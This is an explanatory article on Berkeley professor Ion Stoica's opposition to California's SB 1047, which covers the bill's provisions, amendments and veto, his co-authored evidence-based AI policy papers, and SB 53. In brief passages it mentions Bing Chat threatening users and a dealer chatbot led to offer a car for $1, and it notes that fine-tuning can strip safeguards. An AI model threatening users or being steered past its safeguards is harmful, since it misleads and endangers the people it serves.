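# Ion Stoica's opposition to SB 1047 and advocacy for open AI models

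## Who is Ion Stoica, and what would SB 1047 have required?

Ion Stoica is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. In 2024 he publicly opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He believed openness is safer because it lets many people examine and test powerful models. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

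Stoica has said little on the record about the subject. In Gizmodo's *AI's Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law*, from June 2024, Stoica called open source "our best hope to stay ahead" because it brings together transparent safety tests, and contrasted it with "letting a few powerful companies control AI in secrecy". Gizmodo printed the remark among objections to SB 1047, though Stoica names no provision of the bill in the quoted sentence.

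### Stoica's projects and companies

Stoica directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, which researches cloud computing and AI systems. *Ion Stoica*, the AI Conference's speaker biography for a panel on SB 1047 with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, lists the main projects. Apache Spark splits the processing of very large data sets among many computers. Ray does a similar job for Python programs, including those that train AI models. vLLM runs language models. Chatbot Arena shows users two models' answers to the same question, asks which is better, and publicly ranks the models by those votes.

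Much of this work needs models that other people have released. vLLM is useful to someone who already has a model's files. Vicuna, another product of the lab, is a chatbot made by further training Meta's LLaMA model, which was possible only with LLaMA's files.

Stoica's companies grew out of the research. According to USENIX's *Ion Stoica*, Stoica co-founded Conviva, which sells technology for distributing video on a large scale, in 2006, and Databricks, which sells products and services built on Spark, in 2013. Anyscale followed in 2019. It is built on Ray and sells tools for running Python programs across many machines, especially for AI, according to Dataversity's *Ion Stoica*. Some press accounts call Stoica a "co-founder", while Gizmodo used "executive chairman of Databricks". Both are correct but incomplete, since Stoica is also executive chairman of Anyscale. For Conviva, the biographies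 list Stoica only as a co-founder.

So Stoica had a commercial interest in open software as well as a scholarly one. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Databricks Founder Ion Stoica*, Stoica described the Databricks strategy as "if Spark wins, we are going to win." The company gives the underlying software away, then tries to sell the best product built on it. This commercial interest doesn't count against Stoica's arguments, but it is useful context for reading them.

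### Open weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", although strictly an open-source model must also come with its code and, on some definitions, its training data, under a free licence.

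A company that keeps its model's weights private can block a user, watch for misuse, fix a fault or withdraw the model. It loses most of that control once it publishes the weights. It can take down the download page and post a corrected version, but nobody has to install the correction, and old copies keep working on machines it cannot reach. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, saw a real risk of irreversible harm from releasing weights, despite the benefits of open models. The same permanence is a large part of the appeal for university labs and startups, because no supplier can change or withdraw the model they use.

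### The final bill, step by step

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The description below is based on the version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

The duties would have fallen on developers of "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers), where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Once computing becomes cheaper than that, a developer could go well past 10^26 operations without reaching the dollar threshold and falling under the bill. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

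In mid-2024 these thresholds were very high. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Meta's Llama 3, one of the most popular open models at the time, did not meet the thresholds, though Gizmodo expected Meta's models to do so eventually.

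Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified copies. But a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, since the June version of the definition had no cost condition. It might not have mattered much, because the developer's tests had to account for later modification by any means, including cheap fine-tuning.

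The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be a serious crime for a person; and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The word "release" matters for open models because publishing weights is a release.

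Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for others modifying the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying it out. The bill would also have required the developer to publish a copy of the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and to review the protocol every year.

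Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released or used the model.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A catastrophe would not by itself have proved a breach. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Under the bill, these factors were relevant but not conclusive, so a developer could not have been certain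 in advance that a good protocol was enough.

The shutdown requirement became one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Developers would have had to be able to stop training a covered model, and to shut down the model and any derivatives under their control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Committee staff read the bill that way in June, when they assured open-source users that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Separately, operators of very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off the machines on which those customers trained or ran models. A firm running a downloaded model on that scale could therefore have lost access to those machines, but it would have kept its copy of the model.

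From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers would have been protected from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including concerns about models too small to fall under the bill's other requirements.

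The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages and court orders. Developers who violated its safety duties could have faced civil penalties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would have been just over $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to users in return for access, so a company could not have published its weights under a licence that made downloaders take on its liability.

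The bill also called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers and startups cheaper access to computing power. A 14-member consortium would have designed it, but no work would have started until the legislature voted money for it.

### What changed between February and August

Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to the versions listed on FastDemocracy's legislative tracker under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The early drafts were stricter. They required developers to make a formal safety determination before training, as the law firm DLA Piper explained in *California’s SB-1047* (2024). A March version, analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, covered any model above 10^26 operations or with similar performance, regardless of cost. The largest round of changes came on August 15. Calvin's *SB 1047 August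 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes these changes. It was written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was not neutral because it co-sponsored the bill, but the final text confirms the changes it lists.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | March: over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Developer's standard | June: "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
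| Fine-tuning by others | June: duties from 3 × 10^25 operations, a figure the state could change from 2027 | A $10 million minimum as well, which no agency could lower |
| Shutdown | June: definition listed covered models without limiting them to those the developer controls | Only models and derivatives under the developer's control |
| Regulator | June: a new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | An existing agency and a nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community |
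| Audits | June: from 2028 | From 2026 |
| CalCompute | June: Department of Technology | University of California, as far as possible |

Most of these changes favoured developers, and those in the fine-tuning and shutdown rows addressed specific complaints from users of open models. The changes on audits and publication were unfavourable to developers. Earlier versions had required them to send their safety protocols to the regulator, while the August text required them to publish redacted copies. The amendments did not remove the main risk for a company that wanted to publish the weights of a covered model. It still had to judge, before an irreversible release, what other people might do with the model.

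### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. In June, a large technology trade group wrote to Governor Newsom asking him not to sign it, Gizmodo reported. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29.

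In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected above all to the use of size as a measure of danger, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

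The bill's text supports Newsom's criticism about small models. The state could have adjusted the operation threshold, but covering a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would have required a new law. That is a reason to broaden the bill, however, whereas his complaint about basic functions is a reason to narrow it. Wiener pointed to this conflict in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, summing up the governor's criticism as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

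In his veto message, Newsom wrote of protecting innovation in general terms but did not mention open models or the argument that the bill would stop companies from publishing their weights. He agreed that California should act before a major catastrophe and allowed that a state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. As staff noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the new bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

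## What did Stoica argue against the bill, and did the argument fit its text?

Stoica's case against SB 1047 is spread across one sentence in an interview, two public events and an open letter. Neither the sentence nor the letter refers to a particular clause of the bill, so comparing his argument with the text requires some inference.

### What Stoica said and signed

The Gizmodo interview, published in June 2024, came first. In the sentence Gizmodo printed, Stoica praised open source for its transparent safety tests. This supports openness, but it is an argument against SB 1047 only if the bill would reduce openness, which Stoica did not claim in that sentence. Elsewhere in the article, the reporter described a general fear that the bill would lead companies such as Meta and the French developer Mistral to cut back or end their open releases. Anjney Midha, a venture capitalist on Mistral's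 board, said the bill would "completely kill, crush, and slow down" open-source startups.

On September 12, two weeks after the bill passed, Carnegie California held an hour-long online debate. According to the announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024), two speakers would argue for and two against the motion that the bill in its current form would "do more good than harm". Besides Stoica, the speakers were Lauren Wagner, a technology adviser who had worked at Meta and Google; Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches tort law at Yale. The announcement does not list who was on each side, but Stoica and Wagner both signed the letter asking for a veto, so they were presumably the two opponents.

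Stoica was also due to discuss the bill with Wiener and a San Francisco Standard journalist on The AI Conference's *AI Regulatory Panel SB 1047 & Beyond*. The topics in the undated listing included the effect on innovation and how startups and large companies might have to adapt.

No transcript or working recording of either event appears to be public. The video link on the Carnegie Endowment page is broken, and no post by Stoica about the bill has come to light. The listings suggest that Stoica was willing to argue about the bill in public with its author and one of its main backers, but they don't record what he said.

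The *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto is the most direct evidence of Stoica's opposition. Its signatories wrote that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses. They said they favoured regulation "grounded in evidence and concretely making AI safer", an idea that Stoica and other researchers developed in a paper the same month. Stoica comes first of 228 signatories, ahead of the Berkeley professors Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. The letter has no named author, and Stoica's position might mean that he helped to organise it, or only that he signed early. The list is dated September 16, 2023, an obvious slip for 2024.

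Many signatories added a message to the governor. Stoica did not, but Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models" and that AI research, including research on safety, depends on such development. The two are colleagues and signed the same letter, but Stoica may not share the views in Gonzalez's message.

A statement by university researchers should be read with the same caution. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reported in August that faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses had signed it, along with postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. The signatories feared that the bill would discourage open releases and so harm research. They also called the forecasting of AI risk unscientific and considered the bill's "near-term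 carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient. Stoica's campus, Berkeley, was one of the seven, but CalChamber printed no names and he is not known to have signed, so the statement is evidence of what researchers around him thought, not of his own view.

### How the argument goes

Reports on the bill's other opponents include the missing claim, that the bill would reduce openness. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, these opponents' "ultimate fear" was that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to train their own. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* gives much the same account.

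The most plausible argument connecting Stoica's Gizmodo interview with the letter has several steps, though he is not on record as having set it out. SB 1047 would make developers answerable for what other people do with their weights, so large firms would become less willing to release them. Universities and startups that build on those weights would then lose them, and the outside testing that Stoica described to Gizmodo would be lost too. The text of the bill bears only on the earlier steps, not on whether outside testing makes AI safer.

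### A university lab fine-tunes Llama

Some opponents argued more simply that the bill would directly burden universities and small companies. In a *Fortune* commentary that CalChamber quoted, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that it would "hamstring academic AI research". But an academic lab was far from having any duties under the bill, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a university lab wants to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had released by the time of the veto, on one billion tokens (words or parts of words) of medical text. A standard estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the model's weights. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained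 it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

- Meta's original training: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations
- The lab's fine-tuning: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 operations

| Training run | Operations | Threshold in the bill | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trains Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | More than 10^26 | 38% |
| The lab fine-tunes it | 2.4 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^25 | 0.008% |

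Meta's model was well below the operation threshold, so it was not a covered model, whatever it cost. The fine-tuning rules applied only to people who fine-tuned a covered model, so they did not apply to the lab. Even if they had, the lab would have needed to fine-tune on about 12 trillion tokens, not one billion, to reach their threshold.

Now suppose Meta's next model did qualify, with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and, at $1 per 10^18 operations, cost $120 million. Fine-tuning it on the same billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations and cost about $6,000. That is one five-thousandth of the operation threshold and far below the $10 million minimum, so the lab would still have no duties and Meta would have all of them.

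A startup that spent $9 million on fine-tuning would also have had no obligations under the bill's safety rules. A Berkeley lab might have been exempt for another reason. In the California Legislature's final text, only a "person" can be a developer, and the definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it excludes state universities.

Li also worried that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that someone might delete. Wiener had already answered this in May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), where he wrote that the shutdown rule applied only while a model was in its developer's possession, not after its release as open source. He added that the vast majority of startups would have no duties because they did not train such models from scratch. The bill's text did not yet reflect his assurance about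 shutdown when Li wrote in early August, so the worry had some basis, but amendments later that month removed that basis.

Opponents who said the bill regulated academics were wrong about the final text. Any burden on university labs would have come indirectly, through what companies like Meta decided to release.

### Who answers for a modified model?

SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by" the "developer", and it put the same limit on the duty to report safety incidents involving copies and modified versions. The duty to take reasonable care against critical harm had no such limit, which mattered a good deal to a company that wanted to publish a covered model. That duty extended to covered model derivatives in general, including an unmodified copy on a stranger's computer. The legislature evidently knew how to restrict a duty to models the developer controlled, but it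 did not restrict this one.

The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm from them, back to that model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs, but one that has published the weights cannot see what happens on other people's machines and has to rely on something like a hidden mark in the model's output, which a skilled user may be able to remove. The phrase "reasonably possible" would have helped such a company in court, but nobody could have said in advance how much.

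Wiener thought the amendments had dealt with the problem of modified models. After the bill passed, he said developers were not responsible if someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). This is a fair description of very expensive modifications, because someone whose fine-tuning passed both of the bill's thresholds would have become the developer of the resulting model.

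It is a poor description of a cheaply fine-tuned copy. The bill lists "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" among the modifications that the original developer's tests had to cover. A defence lawyer could have used the apparent drafting error about such copies, but few companies would have wanted to rely on it when releasing a model.

Earlier drafts were worse for open developers. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out, the May 16 version let someone modify another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Critics were right to object to this, and the amendments fixed the problem for heavily modified models.

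Wiener's better reply, in the open letter of May, was that Californians could already sue the developer of a model of any size for failing to take reasonable care, and that SB 1047 made this vague duty clearer. He was right about existing law, so opponents were wrong to speak as if liability began with the bill. His claim that the bill made the duty clearer is more doubtful. The final text made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so the old lawsuits would have remained possible. The bill would have added a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and suits by the Attorney General, with capped civil penalties and, in some cases, uncapped punitive damages.

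The bill would have made developers more liable for what others did with their models' weights, but by less than many of its opponents suggested. The harm had to be catastrophic, the model had to have caused or materially enabled it, and a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have been at fault.

### Would the risk of a lawsuit stop a release?

The bill never took effect, so nobody can check this step against experience. There are only predictions, many from people with a stake in the outcome. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open image models, warned that the bill "may unintentionally suppress" open releases on which researchers and small businesses rely. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, accepted that the bill was aimed at large companies' frontier models but objected to its side effects.

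Supporters thought the burden too light to have this effect. In their August *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited AI researchers, Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, and Stuart Russell is Stoica's colleague at Berkeley. They pointed out that the bill had no licensing system, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made companies liable for a catastrophe regardless of fault. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million, and large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures. They added that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if those risks were really science fiction.

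They also told companies threatening to leave the state that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever the head office was. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, who signed the veto letter, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California in response to the bill. Nous was then best known for fine-tuning other companies' open models, so the bill probably would have placed no duties on it. Moving would not have helped it get new weights from Meta either.

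Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was more hesitant. It considered the August version about halfway between the original bill and the amendments it had requested. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. This judgement is somewhat credible because Anthropic expected to train models of the kind the bill covered. The judgement is less useful on open release, because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights and would not have been responsible for copies held by others.

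The critics answered that a narrow duty can still deter if its limits are unclear. Suppose a company about to publish a covered model thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a court will order it to pay $500 million, the bill's minimum for damage from a cyberattack. The expected loss is $5 million, which is small beside a training cost of over $100 million. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $50 million. A company that cannot tell which estimate is closer may prefer to keep the weights private, even if it would have won every case. It can then watch for misuse and charge for access.

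Several people who wrote to Newsom alongside the *Open Letter* also made this point. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, found reasonable care "insufficiently clear". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that companies would have to "make their best guess as to what courts will find", and that the safest course would be to copy everyone else. The bill's text partly supports Chilson's point, since one factor in judging reasonable care was how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Most of those developers kept their weights private in 2024, so a company that published its weights might have looked careless by comparison, even if it had tested its model well.

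Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who shared this view, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the amendments had reduced the harm to the open-source community but that compliance would "still be a significant burden". Stoica probably held a similar position after August, or at least one no more favourable to the bill, since his name was on the veto letter when the bill's text was final.

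But the bill was meant to deter some releases, namely those of models that would give strangers serious help in building a biological weapon. The objection holds only if the bill would also have led companies to abandon reasonably safe releases out of caution. It quite likely would have prevented some, because the standard was loosely worded and a release is permanent. The number is unknown, and the letter Stoica signed includes no estimate.

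### What labs and startups would have lost

If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, universities and startups would have kept the ones they had, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Meta could also have kept releasing models below the bill's thresholds without any duties under it, and every Llama model it had published by September 2024 was below them. The loss would have been limited to later, larger models, which is hard to reconcile with Gonzalez's claim that the bill would "kill" open-source development.

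That could still have been a serious loss. Li asked how universities could train the next generation of AI researchers without access to the proper models. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that promotes open AI, warned that startups would have less access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary ones. The university researchers who complained of "near-term" exemptions seem to have shared this concern. The open models of 2024 fell below the bill's thresholds, but their successors would not if developers kept spending more on training.

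Falling prices would have had the opposite effect. If the cost of computing halved, training the imaginary trillion-parameter model above would cost $60 million instead of $120 million, and a company could publish a new model of that size without falling under the bill. Open models would then have trailed the frontier by however long it took for prices to fall. A startup that summarises contracts might hardly notice the delay, but a lab that studies how the newest models fail would notice immediately, because it couldn't use older models instead.

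## What kind of AI regulation did Stoica support instead?

Stoica co-authored two papers on AI policy, one dated September 24, 2024, five days before the veto of SB 1047, and the other from July 2025. Both papers call for companies to disclose more about their models, for better testing before release, and for a way to track harm afterwards. The first also calls for strong evidence before lawmakers impose demanding rules. These are group positions, since Stoica was one of 17 authors on the first paper and one of 20 on the second, and neither paper indicates who wrote which part or who compromised on what.

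### The 2024 paper: strong evidence for demanding rules

Stoica co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with Bommasani, Arora and others, including Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047 in *Fortune*. The paper used the fight over the bill as an example of how little researchers agreed on. It said that if policymakers pursued "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but it defined neither phrase. Presumably, SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would count as highly committal and a duty to publish test results would not.

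The group's first priority was research on risks, from scams to biological weapons. It wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but a user could find the same explanation with a search engine in ten minutes, the marginal risk is close to zero. If the model also corrects the user's mistakes in the laboratory, the marginal risk could be large. The result depends on the baseline. Each new release may add little risk compared with last year's best open model, even if the total increase over many releases is large.

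The group also thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help, and suggested a registry of capable models. It did not settle which companies the requirements should cover or what those companies should report. It noted that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. This objection also applies to SB 1047, which used the same threshold as Biden's order.

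The next priority was an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release. In proposing it, the group wrote that "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" were likely to emerge in the near future. Stoica thus opposed SB 1047 but signed a paper that took severe future risks seriously. The remaining priorities were research on safer models and on defences such as better computer security, and an effort to encourage discussion within the divided AI community.

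The group hoped these discussions would produce a blueprint of policy responses for different possible conditions, such as a model gaining a particular capability. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what to do if it does.

### What if companies control the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the fullest criticism in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they object that too high a standard can make evidence harder to get, because the companies that a law would regulate hold much of it.

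They give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. If lawmakers wait for proof of danger while companies choose what to disclose, a company can delay regulation by disclosing little. It may also avoid recording dangers, since lawyers warn companies that such records can hurt them in court.

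Casper and colleagues say the evidence that does come out is lopsided. Researchers tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure, and many academic computer scientists have taken money from large technology companies. A clean record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation.

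Casper and colleagues called the Stoica group's milestones "unworkably vague" and pointed out that an existing public database of AI risks arguably met the first one. They also found that five of the 17 authors, including Stoica, had business ties that the group's paper did not disclose. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

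Their solution is to distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI systems, such as a ban on certain releases, from process rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, document their risks and report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban but makes process rules more urgent, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

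The criticism is partly unfair, because the 2024 paper asked for a high standard only for highly committal policy and favoured transparency rules. But the group left the details of those rules for further study, and a company that wanted delay could have quoted the paper approvingly.

The distinction also applies within SB 1047. A lack of evidence was a weak argument against the duties to publish a safety protocol, hire an auditor and report incidents, because these were mostly about process. It was a better argument against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which was also the provision that mattered most for open weights.

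### The 2025 paper: rules that produce evidence

In July 2025 all 17 authors and three new ones published a second paper, in the journal *Science*. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of both, explained its purpose in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Policy should speed up the production of evidence, Bommasani said, to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The group made these recommendations:

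- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release and to work with trusted outside testers. The results should come with details of who paid the testers and how much time and access they had.
- Governments should require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials, because journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.
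- Governments should do more to monitor harm after release, which will take clear standards on who must report, what counts as an incident and who needs to know.
- The law should protect outsiders who study models in good faith. Testing whether a model will help with a crime often means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. This breaks many companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.
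- Governments should strengthen defences that would be useful even without AI, for example by fixing insecure software or paying more attention to companies that sell biological materials.
- Governments should help scientists reach a consensus on the risks, as they have done with climate change.

The legal protection for outside researchers was new, and it is the proposal closest to Stoica's argument for openness. It would give researchers who study closed models some of the freedom they already have with open ones.

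Other changes brought the group closer to its critics. It now recommended that governments require disclosure, whereas in 2024 it had mostly discussed what to study first. It dropped the phrase about a high evidentiary standard and no longer mentioned SB 1047. It also warned that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, citing *Pitfalls* in the same passage, and published its members' business ties, including Stoica's to Databricks and Anyscale.

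This answers most of the criticism about delay, but the group still did not explain how much evidence would justify a ban or another costly requirement. It left matching evidence to policy responses for later work, much as it had in 2024.

### Stoica's engineering approach to reliability

Testing a model requires some idea of what it should do. Stoica addressed this problem in a December 2024 technical paper, *Specifications*, this time as first author. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argued that systems built on language models are unreliable largely because their makers do not describe precisely what each part should do. They wrote that a good specification describes the task and gives a way to check the result.

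One of their examples is a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. The dealer presumably wanted a chatbot that helped customers buy cars, but that describes only the task, not which offers are valid. Stoica and colleagues suggested adding a rule for valid offers, such as a minimum price, and checking every offer against it. If the minimum were, say, $20,000, a simple program could block the $1 offer before the customer saw it, and no one would need to understand why the model made it.

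The paper is about reliability, and its proposals are for engineers rather than lawmakers. The same method can also improve safety by blocking some harmful outputs, such as leaked personal data. But it works best when whoever runs the system wants the check to work, because someone who downloads a model to plan an attack can leave the check out.

The paper also acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to connect particular weights to the meaning of an output, even with full access to a model's weights. So although publishing the weights lets more people find a model's faults, it does not show them where those faults come from.

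### From the joint papers to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Eight of its contributors also co-wrote the *Science* paper, including all three authors who had joined since 2024. Joseph Gonzalez, who had also signed the veto letter, was a senior adviser on the report.

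Stoica reviewed the March 2025 draft but was not an author. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, also reviewed it, so being a reviewer does not show agreement with the conclusions. The report took no position on any bill.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy made recommendations similar to those of the joint papers, but added whistleblower protection and was clearer about what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues included modelling, simulation and historical comparison, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. To show how quickly evidence was arriving, they cited OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

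Wiener's SB 53 was an attempt to turn the report into law, according to a staff analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection produced days before the bill passed. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

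| Subject | 2024 paper | 2025 paper | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Favoured transparency rules, with details to be studied | Major companies should have to disclose more | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Testing before release | Test for dangerous capabilities | Encourage tests, including by outsiders | Large developers must publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part |
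| Harm after release | Collect reports of misuse | Monitor harm, with clear reporting standards | Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days |
| Outside researchers | No specific protection | Legal protection for good-faith research | No specific protection |
| Whistleblowers | Not discussed | Not discussed | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
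| Open models | No separate rules | No separate rules | No exemption |

SB 53's rules on published frameworks are close to what Stoica's group wanted. The law requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but does not set a standard they must meet. Its incident rules also follow the group's general idea, though they are narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

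The law is weaker than the report in other ways. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions, which therefore do not protect an outside tester who finds a danger. The revenue threshold also goes against the report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against judging developers by general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Business groups quoted this passage in their objections to SB 53.

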